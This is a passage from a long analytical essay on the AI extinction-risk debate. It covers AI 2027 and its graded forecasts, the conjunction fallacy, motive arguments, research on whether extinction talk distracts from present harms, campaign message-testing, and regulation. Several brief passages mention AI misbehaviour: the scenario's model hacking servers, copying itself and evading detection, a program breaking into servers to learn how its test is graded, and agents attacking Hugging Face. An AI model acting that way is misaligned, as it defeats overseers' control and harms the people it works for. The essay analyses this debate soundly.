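The historical claim is largely right. In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball traces the idea back to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872). In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, a company's mass-produced workers rebel and wipe out humanity, and Ball sees only a short leap from there to Skynet, the malevolent computer in the *Terminator* films. But some ideas that begin in novels turn out to be correct, so it is a mistake to reject an idea just because it came from one. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* in 1914, and Leo Szilard had read the book before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

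Where an idea comes from affects how much weight its popularity deserves. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and AI researcher who calls himself a sceptic, argues in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) that talk of existential risk persuades lawmakers and journalists because it confirms beliefs shaped by decades of science fiction. If he is right, the number of worried legislators is poor evidence of danger. Films can also lead people to overlook danger. Someone who expects an army of robots may see nothing alarming in a program that breaks into a company's servers to find out how its test is marked.

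Only the charge of implausibility directly contradicts the warnings, and it needs evidence about timing and causes, which the label "science fiction" can't provide. The NESS (2026), the website of a sceptics' society in New England, calls one well-known scenario a "sci-fi worst-case scenario" but describes part of it as highly plausible. According to the site, people lose the ability to predict an AI system's behaviour as the system grows more advanced, and this is already happening.

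The complaint about vivid detail is about how people reason, and it applies to true stories as well as false ones. *AI 2027*, the scenario The NESS was discussing, is a good test of it.

### The detail in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025) describes how a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds a superintelligence while racing against China. In one of the scenario's two endings, the race continues and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The other ending, in which development slows down, is more hopeful.

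AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it engaging, but Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal was predictive accuracy and that they were not recommending either ending. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. They also warned that their forecast was much less grounded after 2026, and that the final progress to AI that beats all humans at all tasks could happen about five times faster or slower than they depicted.

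City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the scenario to a "doomsday thriller" and to confessions from a psychiatric ward. It concluded that "science fiction is no foundation for serious policymaking" and accused Kokotajlo and colleagues of selling such outcomes as inevitable to justify heavy regulation. But they had presented the scenario as one of many possible futures, and Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that they were obviously going to be wrong "in a bunch of ways".

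City Journal's better argument is that the scenario needs progress to keep compounding, while every major research field eventually reaches diminishing returns. It suggests AI may already have reached that point. The general pattern is real, but it doesn't show when AI will slow down, and Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores has risen faster since 2024 than before.

The psychologist Gary Marcus made a more careful criticism. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he called AI 2027 masterful at making a nightmare vivid, but objected that it gave no probabilities for any other scenario. It reminded him of an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist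 bank teller is also a bank teller. The longer description is more convincing only because the added detail suits Linda.

This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and long scenarios make it easy to commit. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step likely may expect the ending, although it is about twice as likely not to happen as to happen.

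People who worry about AI have known about this problem for a long time. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008), one of the best-known people warning of extinction, discusses the conjunction fallacy, which can make a disaster seem too likely because somebody has told a good story about it. He also describes how a disaster can seem too unlikely because it has never happened. People who live on flood plains refuse insurance even when the government heavily subsidises it, and he cites research suggesting that they cannot conceive of a flood worse than any they have experienced.

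The 33% is also the probability of only one story. If there were three independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 33% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 70%. Real routes to an AI catastrophe overlap, so 70% would be too high for them, but the total can't be lower than the chance of the most likely route. Many details also make no difference to the ending. In *AI 2027*, China builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, but the danger would be much the same if China built it elsewhere.

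The number of steps is also partly the storyteller's choice. A sceptic could split one of the five steps into two and give each half 80%, which would lower the result from 33% to 26% even though nothing about the world had changed.

A story can also give its readers a good reason to change their minds. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, the same mistake as in the Linda problem. But a forecaster who hadn't considered an invasion of Poland would have been right to raise their estimate for a suspension after hearing of the possibility. Readers of *AI 2027* may reasonably become more worried about AI, as long as they don't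 consider the whole story more likely than its ending.

The detail in *AI 2027* also makes its weak points easier to find than those of a general warning that AI might kill everyone. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario implicitly assumes that the leading AI rapidly gains "godlike" powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they are. A reader who thinks that defences would improve as well can reject that assumption and still accept the rest of the scenario.

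### How the predictions have fared

Kokotajlo and colleagues put dates and figures on many of their predictions so that people could check them. In February 2026, two of them checked the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The table gives some of the predictions, and its last row comes from a later review.

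| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company by late 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
| The leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months among US companies |
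| China begins to merge its AI projects under state control in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The coding prediction was far too high. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Lifland and Kokotajlo also admitted that a graph they had published with the scenario contained an error. The length of coding task that AI can complete with an 80% success rate, as measured by METR, has kept up with what their model actually implied, but has grown at only 66% of the pace the graph showed.

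The most recent review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), puts the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. The group removed its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which would include the one on coding, and this may explain part of the improvement. The group named the public salience of AI as its biggest predictive error, because the survey it had chosen to measure salience showed no progress.

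The group grades its own predictions, and it chooses which ones to count and how to weigh them. Its first review gave 75% or 84% when the group averaged the individual predictions in other ways. But the group published its failures, and anyone can check the revenue figures. On this record, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, though it was much closer to events than City Journal's comparison with mental illness would suggest.

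However, nearly all the forecasts the group has been able to grade cover the period up to 2026, and these mostly extended existing trends. A correct forecast of OpenAI's revenue is no evidence that an AI will release biological weapons in 2030. Legislators in particular need to distinguish these two kinds of forecast. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, and a good record on one kind could easily make the other seem more credible.

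### What stories are good for

There is some experimental evidence that stories help people think about the risks of AI. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to list the possible benefits and harms of health products such as stress monitors. One group started at once. Another first read short AI-generated stories in which a product helped or hurt someone. A third group read the stories and also discussed them with simulated experts.

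The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types and used Shannon entropy to measure how widely each group's answers were spread across them. Entropy is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all the types, where p is the share of answers in each type. It is zero when all the answers are of the same type and about 4.09 when they are spread evenly over all 17.

The entropy of the answers was 2.33 in the group without stories, 2.93 in the group that read them, and 3.70 in the group that also discussed them. These values are equivalent to answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types of harm. Damage to health or well-being, loss of a service, and violations of privacy made up 79% of the answers in the group without stories. Only the group that discussed the stories mentioned political harms or violence that technology makes easier.

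In this study, stories widened the range of disasters people considered, whereas City Journal's complaint suggests that stories fix people's minds on a single lurid one. The range of benefits also grew, from an entropy of 2.41 to 3.24 and 3.87, so the stories didn't simply frighten people.

The study was small, though, and most participants had technical backgrounds. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44 for harms on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody discussed the products without reading the stories, so we can't tell how much of the final increase came from the discussion. Some participants may also have repeated harms they had just read about. Most importantly, Zhao and colleagues measured the range of harms, not their likelihood, so a group that listed many types of far-fetched harm would have scored very well.

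The study is therefore compatible with the Linda experiment. Stories help people think of possibilities but are a poor way to judge how likely those possibilities are. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that an unreleased model might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. Whatever probability a regulator reading this in 2025 gave to the story's ending, they had a reason to ask whether any rule covered models that companies use only internally. Most of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face ran on such a model.

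### The claim that companies sell fear

Ng also attributes the warnings to commercial motives. In October 2023 he told The Australian Financial Review that the idea of AI causing human extinction was "massively, colossally dumb", and that large technology companies were spreading it to avoid competing with open-source AI. ReadWrite reports that he called this a "regulatory capture campaign", meaning an effort to get regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to govern. He singled out his former student Sam Altman for signing the May 2023 statement on extinction. Ng favoured transparency requirements but thought licences would "crush innovation". In December, according to Constantin, he told the Senate forum that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them.

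By October 2026, NDTV Profit reports, he thought companies had three motives for talking about the end of the world: to get publicity, to convince investors that their technology must be very powerful, and to get governments to block free alternatives to the models they have spent billions on training. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, has also suggested that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of the companies' stock market debuts. The investor Steve Eisman thinks the companies know they have no lasting advantage over competitors and are trying to "manufacture a crisis that will create regulation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

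The mechanism behind regulatory capture is real, since a fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If complying with a law costs every company $2 million a year, a firm with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.01% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million spends 20%. A research group that gives its model away has no sales revenue to cover the cost.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making, also thinks the companies are promoting fear, but for almost the opposite reason. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he argues that they talk up future dangers to escape rules on present ones. He sees this as a reversal of the tobacco industry's method. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm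 by asking for more research. He points out that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and seconds later praised voluntary rules that the AI companies had designed.

Kayser-Bril also notes that official documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 never mentioned the collapse of society. But OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last of those documents and von der Leyen's speech, and officials may have changed their minds because the technology had changed. He attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, although the Center for AI Safety wrote and published it. He mostly infers the companies' motive from who benefited.

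In Prospect, Ball argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, so journalists treat its employees as the only experts. He thinks the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves, so his version of the argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. His argument is a good reason to consult more kinds of experts. But people who believe their own warnings are not using them as a sales tactic, even if the warnings increase sales.

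### Lobbying, independent warnings and the other side's interests

Ng thinks AI companies want regulation, and Kayser-Bril thinks they want to avoid it. If lobbying for a law and lobbying against it both count as proof of a fear campaign, then the companies' lobbying can't be used to test the theory.

The companies' lobbying only partly fits Ng's version. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models, as Ng would predict. But a month later TIME reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category of the AI Act. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill's cost threshold would have exempted most start-ups. Anthropic supported California's second, less strict bill.

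The record fits the more modest theory that the companies prefer light rules they helped write. Most industries do, whether or not they believe their products are dangerous, so we can't tell from the record whether the warnings are sincere.

The timing of the first warnings is also hard to explain by commercial motive. Yudkowsky's chapter appeared in 2008 and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. When Ng first made his remark about Mars, he was answering people such as Stephen Hawking, who had no AI product to sell. Companies may have amplified the fear, but they did not invent it. According to Constantin, The Next Web's reporters found that the posts after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 came from imitation rather than coordination.

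Some of the people warning about AI have left the companies that would benefit from the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts how Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in mid-2024. The AI Impacts surveys probably included too few employees of the leading companies to account for the worried answers. Salvaggio, who thinks the evidence for superintelligence is flimsy, says from his experience at the AI risk community's conferences that it is "not full of cynics and frauds".

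Almost everyone in this debate has some stake in it. Campaigners need donations, and forecasters have reputations to protect. The AI Futures Project says its chief operating officer also helps manage an AI venture fund. But these interests differ from those of a company that wants to suppress its competitors, and they don't all favour the same policy.

People who dismiss the risk also have financial interests. Jensen Huang, who called the warnings "made up", runs the company that sells most of the chips for training AI, and a slowdown would reduce its sales. A slowdown would also hold back the laboratory of Mark Zuckerberg, who says that competition and liability already give companies enough reason to be safe. Ng founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to use AI, and runs a fund that builds AI start-ups. If a financial interest were enough to refute someone's claims, it would refute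 Huang's and Ng's as well as Altman's.

### What a motive can show

A person's motive for giving a warning affects how strong the warning is as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a danger is serious. An independent scientist would warn you 80% of the time if it were serious and 20% of the time if it were not, so her warning should raise your estimate to about 31%. A company that profits from fear would warn you 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 80% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise your estimate only to about 11%.

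The company's warning is almost no evidence of danger, but it also gives you no reason to lower your estimate below 10%. The warning would be a reason to do so only if the company were more likely to warn you when there was no danger than when there was. Ng's account of the incentives is therefore a good reason to ignore much of what AI executives say about extinction, but it doesn't support his own estimate of one in 10 million. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) similarly write in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the executives' calls for a slowdown may be self-serving, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

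A speaker's motive matters most when the audience has only the speaker's word, as with Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. It matters less when the speaker loses money by speaking or when others can check the claim. OpenAI gave up a product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so advertising is an unlikely motive. AISI, which has no investors to attract, ran the cyberattack tests that showed how quickly AI is improving. Hugging Face was the first to report the July attack, so that report can't have been part of OpenAI's publicity.

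## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

The fourth claim in Ng's comparison with Mars was that even sincere warnings can do harm if they take attention away from something more important. Many people who agree with him about little else also make this claim. In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* argued in an editorial that talk of an AI doomsday detracts from the risks AI poses today. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial argued that such talk encourages countries to race to build AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules.

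Other critics made similar points. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, called talk of extinction a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that politicians also benefit, because talk of a distant disaster distracts voters from present ones that politicians have failed to deal with.

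These critics treat two claims as one, though they need different evidence. The first is that people who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination or fraud. The second is that talk of extinction leads legislators, regulators, funders and newspapers to spend less time and money on such harms. Either could be true without the other. A legislative committee might spend the spring on superintelligence instead of holding a hearing on biased hiring software, even if voters worry about that software as much as ever. Voters might also lose interest in bias while an agency with a fixed budget and a legal duty to investigate it continues to do so.

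### Whether people worry less about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about present threats, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how much the groups worried about each kind of risk.

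Participants who read headlines about catastrophe worried more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about present harms, including biased decisions and job losses, than about catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

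This is the best evidence on the question because the researchers chose what each participant read. Greater worry about extinction did not reduce worry about AI's other harms, which it should have done if people had only a fixed amount of worry about AI.

An experiment that finds no fall in worry can still miss a small one. Suppose, for illustration, that each experiment divided 3,600 people evenly among four groups. Each experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between two groups, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 55th percentile of worry. It could easily miss a smaller effect. An experiment that uses a single set of headlines also can't show whether an effect would build up in people who read about extinction every week or wear off by the next morning.

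The experiments also leave out the way stories compete for space. A newspaper that leads with extinction has to give some other story less prominence. Measuring this effect requires comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about discrimination instead. If the second group worries more about discrimination, an editor who replaces a discrimination story with an extinction story reduces public concern about discrimination, even though the extinction story has no such effect on its own. Whether editors do this is a question about institutions that surveys of readers can't answer.

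### Whether institutions do less about present harms

Swoboda and colleagues restated the argument of the *Nature* editorial and similar texts as a chain of causes, in which talk of extinction has four effects that distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. The table gives their answers.

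| Supposed effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment has certainly grown | No evidence that it does | Not necessarily, since the money could support work on both |
| Executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly, but academics, politicians and campaigners also take part | Probably not, since executives already had power and money | It could |
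| Companies steer the debate towards future risks | Little evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Their best point is about the first effect. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, just as extinction became a popular subject. But ChatGPT had recently come out, giving people reasons both to invest in AI and to worry about it, so funding and talk of extinction could have risen together even if neither affected the other.

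On the second effect, they point out that executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks *down*, as in tobacco and energy. On the third, they cite Google's response in February 2024, when its Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results unacceptable, and Google took the feature offline. This shows that a company will deal with a present harm that embarrasses it in public, but it is much weaker evidence about harms that embarrass nobody, such as a screening program that rejects qualified applicants without anyone noticing.

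They are least convincing on politicians. Their main evidence is that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed bills on deepfakes. But the distraction argument is about effort as well as results, and legislators had worked on SB 1047 for months before the veto. Newsom has also since signed SB 53. The bills he signed just before the veto show that California could deal with both subjects in one session, but not whether it would have passed more such bills without SB 1047.

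Swoboda and colleagues accept that there can be some trade-offs. People who mainly fear bias may want developers to remove prejudice from the training data, which people who mainly fear superintelligence may consider useless for their purpose. If a budget covers only one project, the other group's project will go unfunded. Measures that serve both groups, such as testing models before release, avoid this conflict.

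### Money, searches and places on the agenda

Swoboda and colleagues base their account of what institutions did on data that Grunewald collected in 2023, the year extinction first became a major subject in AI policy. The figures are old, but they cover the period when critics first complained of distraction. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the annual amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on the present harms of AI.

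Grunewald also found that people searched online for the best-known critics of present harms about as often after the spring of 2023 as before, or more often. After allowing for general interest in AI, he estimated that when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about AI and copyright fell by about 0.3, while those for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3. For most of the other topics and people, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

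These figures rule out a collapse in support for work on present harms, but they don't show whether support grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, because almost everything connected with AI received more money and attention after ChatGPT. If grants for present harms rose from $10 million to $20 million while grants for preventing extinction rose from $5 million to $40 million, work on present harms would have twice as much money, but its share of the total would fall from two thirds to one third. Its supporters might feel neglected, but they would have lost funding only if they would otherwise have received more than $20 million. The Ford Foundation's grants are little evidence of whether such a loss occurred, since a foundation that cares about social justice was always unlikely to spend the money on superintelligence.

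The critics have a better case on agendas, because an agenda has limited room. At the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain held in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming and leave habitat loss to others. That may well explain the programme, but discriminatory software is also sold across borders, and a minister who attended would have heard much less about it than about existential risk.

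An agenda can have a lasting effect by influencing what governments measure. AISI, which Britain set up at the time of the summit, has produced much of the best public evidence on cyberattacks and AI agents that disobey instructions. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Legislators who want evidence before they regulate will find more of it on the dangers that the state pays people to test. Documented harms could therefore get less attention even if nobody denied them. But the government justified the change on grounds of national security and crime, so talk of extinction is at most part of the explanation.

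To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure what institutions do about present harms, for example by counting investigations into discrimination and fraud, the staff hours spent on them, committee hearings and grants. They would also need a good estimate of what would have happened without the talk of extinction, which neither Swoboda and colleagues nor Grunewald tried to make.

Researchers can use a sudden warning to test whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms, because legislators don't choose its date. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, for example, some agencies and committees took up his warning and others ignored it. Suppose that the agencies that took it up go from 40 discrimination cases a year to 44, while similar agencies that ignored it go from 40 to 52. The warning may have reduced the first group's total by eight cases. Researchers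 who looked only at that group would miss the loss, because its total still rose. They would also have to check where the staff went, since the two groups might differ for some other reason, such as a hiring freeze.

### Belief, support for a law and willingness to act

Attention to a danger is useful only if somebody does something about it. People may believe that a danger is real and even want a law against it but do nothing to get one passed, so evidence about beliefs and policy support doesn't show what will make people act.

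Talk of extinction can change beliefs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70% among the audience at a Harvard event. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most.

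*UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, describes overwhelming public support for more active regulation of AI. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, calls the distance between such concern and active participation a "mobilization gap". On Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, the group proposed a study of which harms would move people to take part.

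### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab ran the trial in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, the organisation registered its plan in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults and measured their willingness to act after they had read about various harms from AI. Environmental damage scored highest on the resulting index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction, the lowest, 14.

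A score of 100 almost certainly represents the most effective harm in the trial, since no text could persuade every reader to do everything a campaigner might ask. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. How bad it is depends on what zero represents. Suppose zero represents people who read about none of the harms, and 20% of them would sign a petition. If 27% would sign after reading about the environment and 21% after reading about extinction, the increases would be seven percentage points and one, giving scores of 100 and about 14. A sevenfold difference on the index could thus be a gap of six people in a hundred.

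Chance could produce a gap of about that size. Social Change Lab proposed eight groups, and if the trial kept that number, each had roughly 430 people. When about a quarter of people sign, two groups of that size that read the same text would differ by nearly six percentage points or more about one time in 20. An index that combined several measures could be more precise than a count of signatures, and the ranking may well be right. But with a trial of this size, the scores are probably less precise than they look.

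The trial measured action as well as opinions, and by the end more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were also more willing to act if the harm was happening now or threatened others they felt responsible for. This fits the low score for extinction, which seems distant and would leave nobody to rescue. But Social Change Lab could choose which text people read, not which emotion they felt, so anger may not have caused them to act. People who readily sign petitions may also get angry more easily.

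### The Seismic Foundation's message test

The Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Participants judged which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

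They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important. In the simplest version of the score, a message that appears 100 times and is picked as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 15 times gets (40 − 15) ÷ 100, or +0.25. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling scores zero.

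Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did very well. The messages about children varied least, so exact wording mattered less there. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Participants more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

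MaxDiff can produce only a ranking. Each question yields one winner and one loser, so the scores sum to zero, and some messages would score below zero even if all 18 were extremely persuasive. Existential risk came last because participants thought the other themes would move them more, which doesn't show that it fails to move people. Participants may also have misjudged what would move them. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected them with political action, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Jobs ranked first when people judged messages but scored only 58 in the trial that measured willingness to act, although the two studies also differed in country, method and the harms they included. For example, the Seismic test had no messages about the environment, the theme that did best in Britain.

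The ranking doesn't cleanly separate present harms from future ones either. AI weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic risk, yet they outscored inequality, which people can see around them. Trippenbach and colleagues say existential risk scored poorly because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond poorly to things unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations on messages about AI. The first fits the results badly, since a message about weapons of mass destruction also reminds people of death. The explanation about familiarity has more support, since people have at least seen pictures of Hiroshima.

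### What people did after real warnings

The evidence that warnings of extinction fail to move people is more mixed outside surveys. The LessWrong post compares a London protest of about 300 people in February 2026, which it calls the biggest yet by the campaign group PauseAI, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But joining a march takes much more time than signing a petition, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The march was also about more than extinction. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes it as a joint event with a new group, Pull the Plug, where people also protested about labour, art and democracy. Frieda Lurken, one of that group's founders, said campaigners could talk about both present harms and future dangers without setting them against each other.

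The post also claims that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and credits these figures to the Seismic Foundation. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the foundation's survey as evidence that this concern has held steady at around 60%. The reported drop and the steady 60% can't both describe answers to the same question, so neither reliably supports the claim that years of warnings have backfired.

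The warnings of 2026 brought in volunteers. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, volunteer sign-ups for PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week, and that they reached 681 in the week when Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone.

This is compatible with extinction coming last in both tests. Coxon's post had 100 million views, so 681 volunteers is fewer than one for every 146,000 views. No survey of a few thousand people could detect an effect that small, but a movement that had been recruiting 100 volunteers a week would notice it at once. A message that leaves nearly everyone unmoved is a poor way to get a million signatures, but it can still be the best way to find the few people who will volunteer.

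Campaigners can also use both kinds of message, one after the other. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends a story that starts with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moves to the Hugging Face attack, and finally to catastrophic misuse and AI that threatens people by itself. Engagious found that this story worked with men and women of both political leanings. The firm studied how people reacted to messages, not what they did afterwards, but its finding suggests that people who begin by worrying about present harms will listen to a warning about catastrophe.

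### Ng's objection and the campaigners' case

In 2023, the critics feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms. By late 2025, some of the people most worried about extinction were advising each other to talk about jobs and children. Ng objected in 2026 that this kind of message testing is a search for whatever will turn people against AI.

He is right about what the tests measure. A message scores well if it moves people, whether or not it is true, so a false claim about data centres' water use could beat an accurate one about cyberattacks. Trippenbach and colleagues nearly concede this. They explain that people judge a danger to be common if examples come easily to mind, so a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot may seem more typical than it is. They then recommend such stories "regardless of how common they may be". The LessWrong post says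 of opponents of data centres that "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones."

The campaigners reply that the public was already concerned. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't change how people vote. Trippenbach and colleagues add that when the public isn't paying attention, lobbyists and officials settle policy between themselves, and the industry has far more lobbyists. On this view, campaigners test messages to find out which real worry a person already has and start the conversation there. *Messages frames and messengers* proposes a permanent body to do this testing, modelled on the British group Climate Outreach,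 that would publish its findings as a free and neutral toolkit.

Ng's objection also doesn't show that the worries are unfounded. In 2015 he himself considered jobs a bigger concern than evil AI. Companies choose their words for effect, so it seems reasonable for their critics to find out which words work too. A campaigner doesn't deceive anyone by picking the most persuasive of several true statements, as long as they also say how common the harm is.

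How campaigners use the support they gain is a greater cause for unease. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They worry that politicians might stop at shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots. But a parent who signed a petition because of those suicides may have wanted an age limit, and might not prefer an audit of a model's hacking skills. Campaigners can avoid misleading that parent by stating on the petition which law they want and which dangers they want it for. They might lose some signatures by doing so, but they could test this.

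## Which harms the rules cover

Campaigners and companies choose their words carefully because they expect words to affect laws. Political scientists use the term "framing" for the choice of which features of an issue to stress. If framing decides which harms governments regulate, rules on catastrophic risk should have multiplied while leaders were warning of extinction and stalled once they turned to other subjects. Leaders' language changed sharply between 2023 and 2026, so we can compare it with what the rules cover and when legislators wrote them.

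### The harms in the main rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly regulates AI by what people use it for. It bans a few practices and puts duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit checks. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to do this.

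New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover only catastrophic risk from frontier models. The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) with the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026.

| Rule | Harms named | Threshold | Main duties | When they bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
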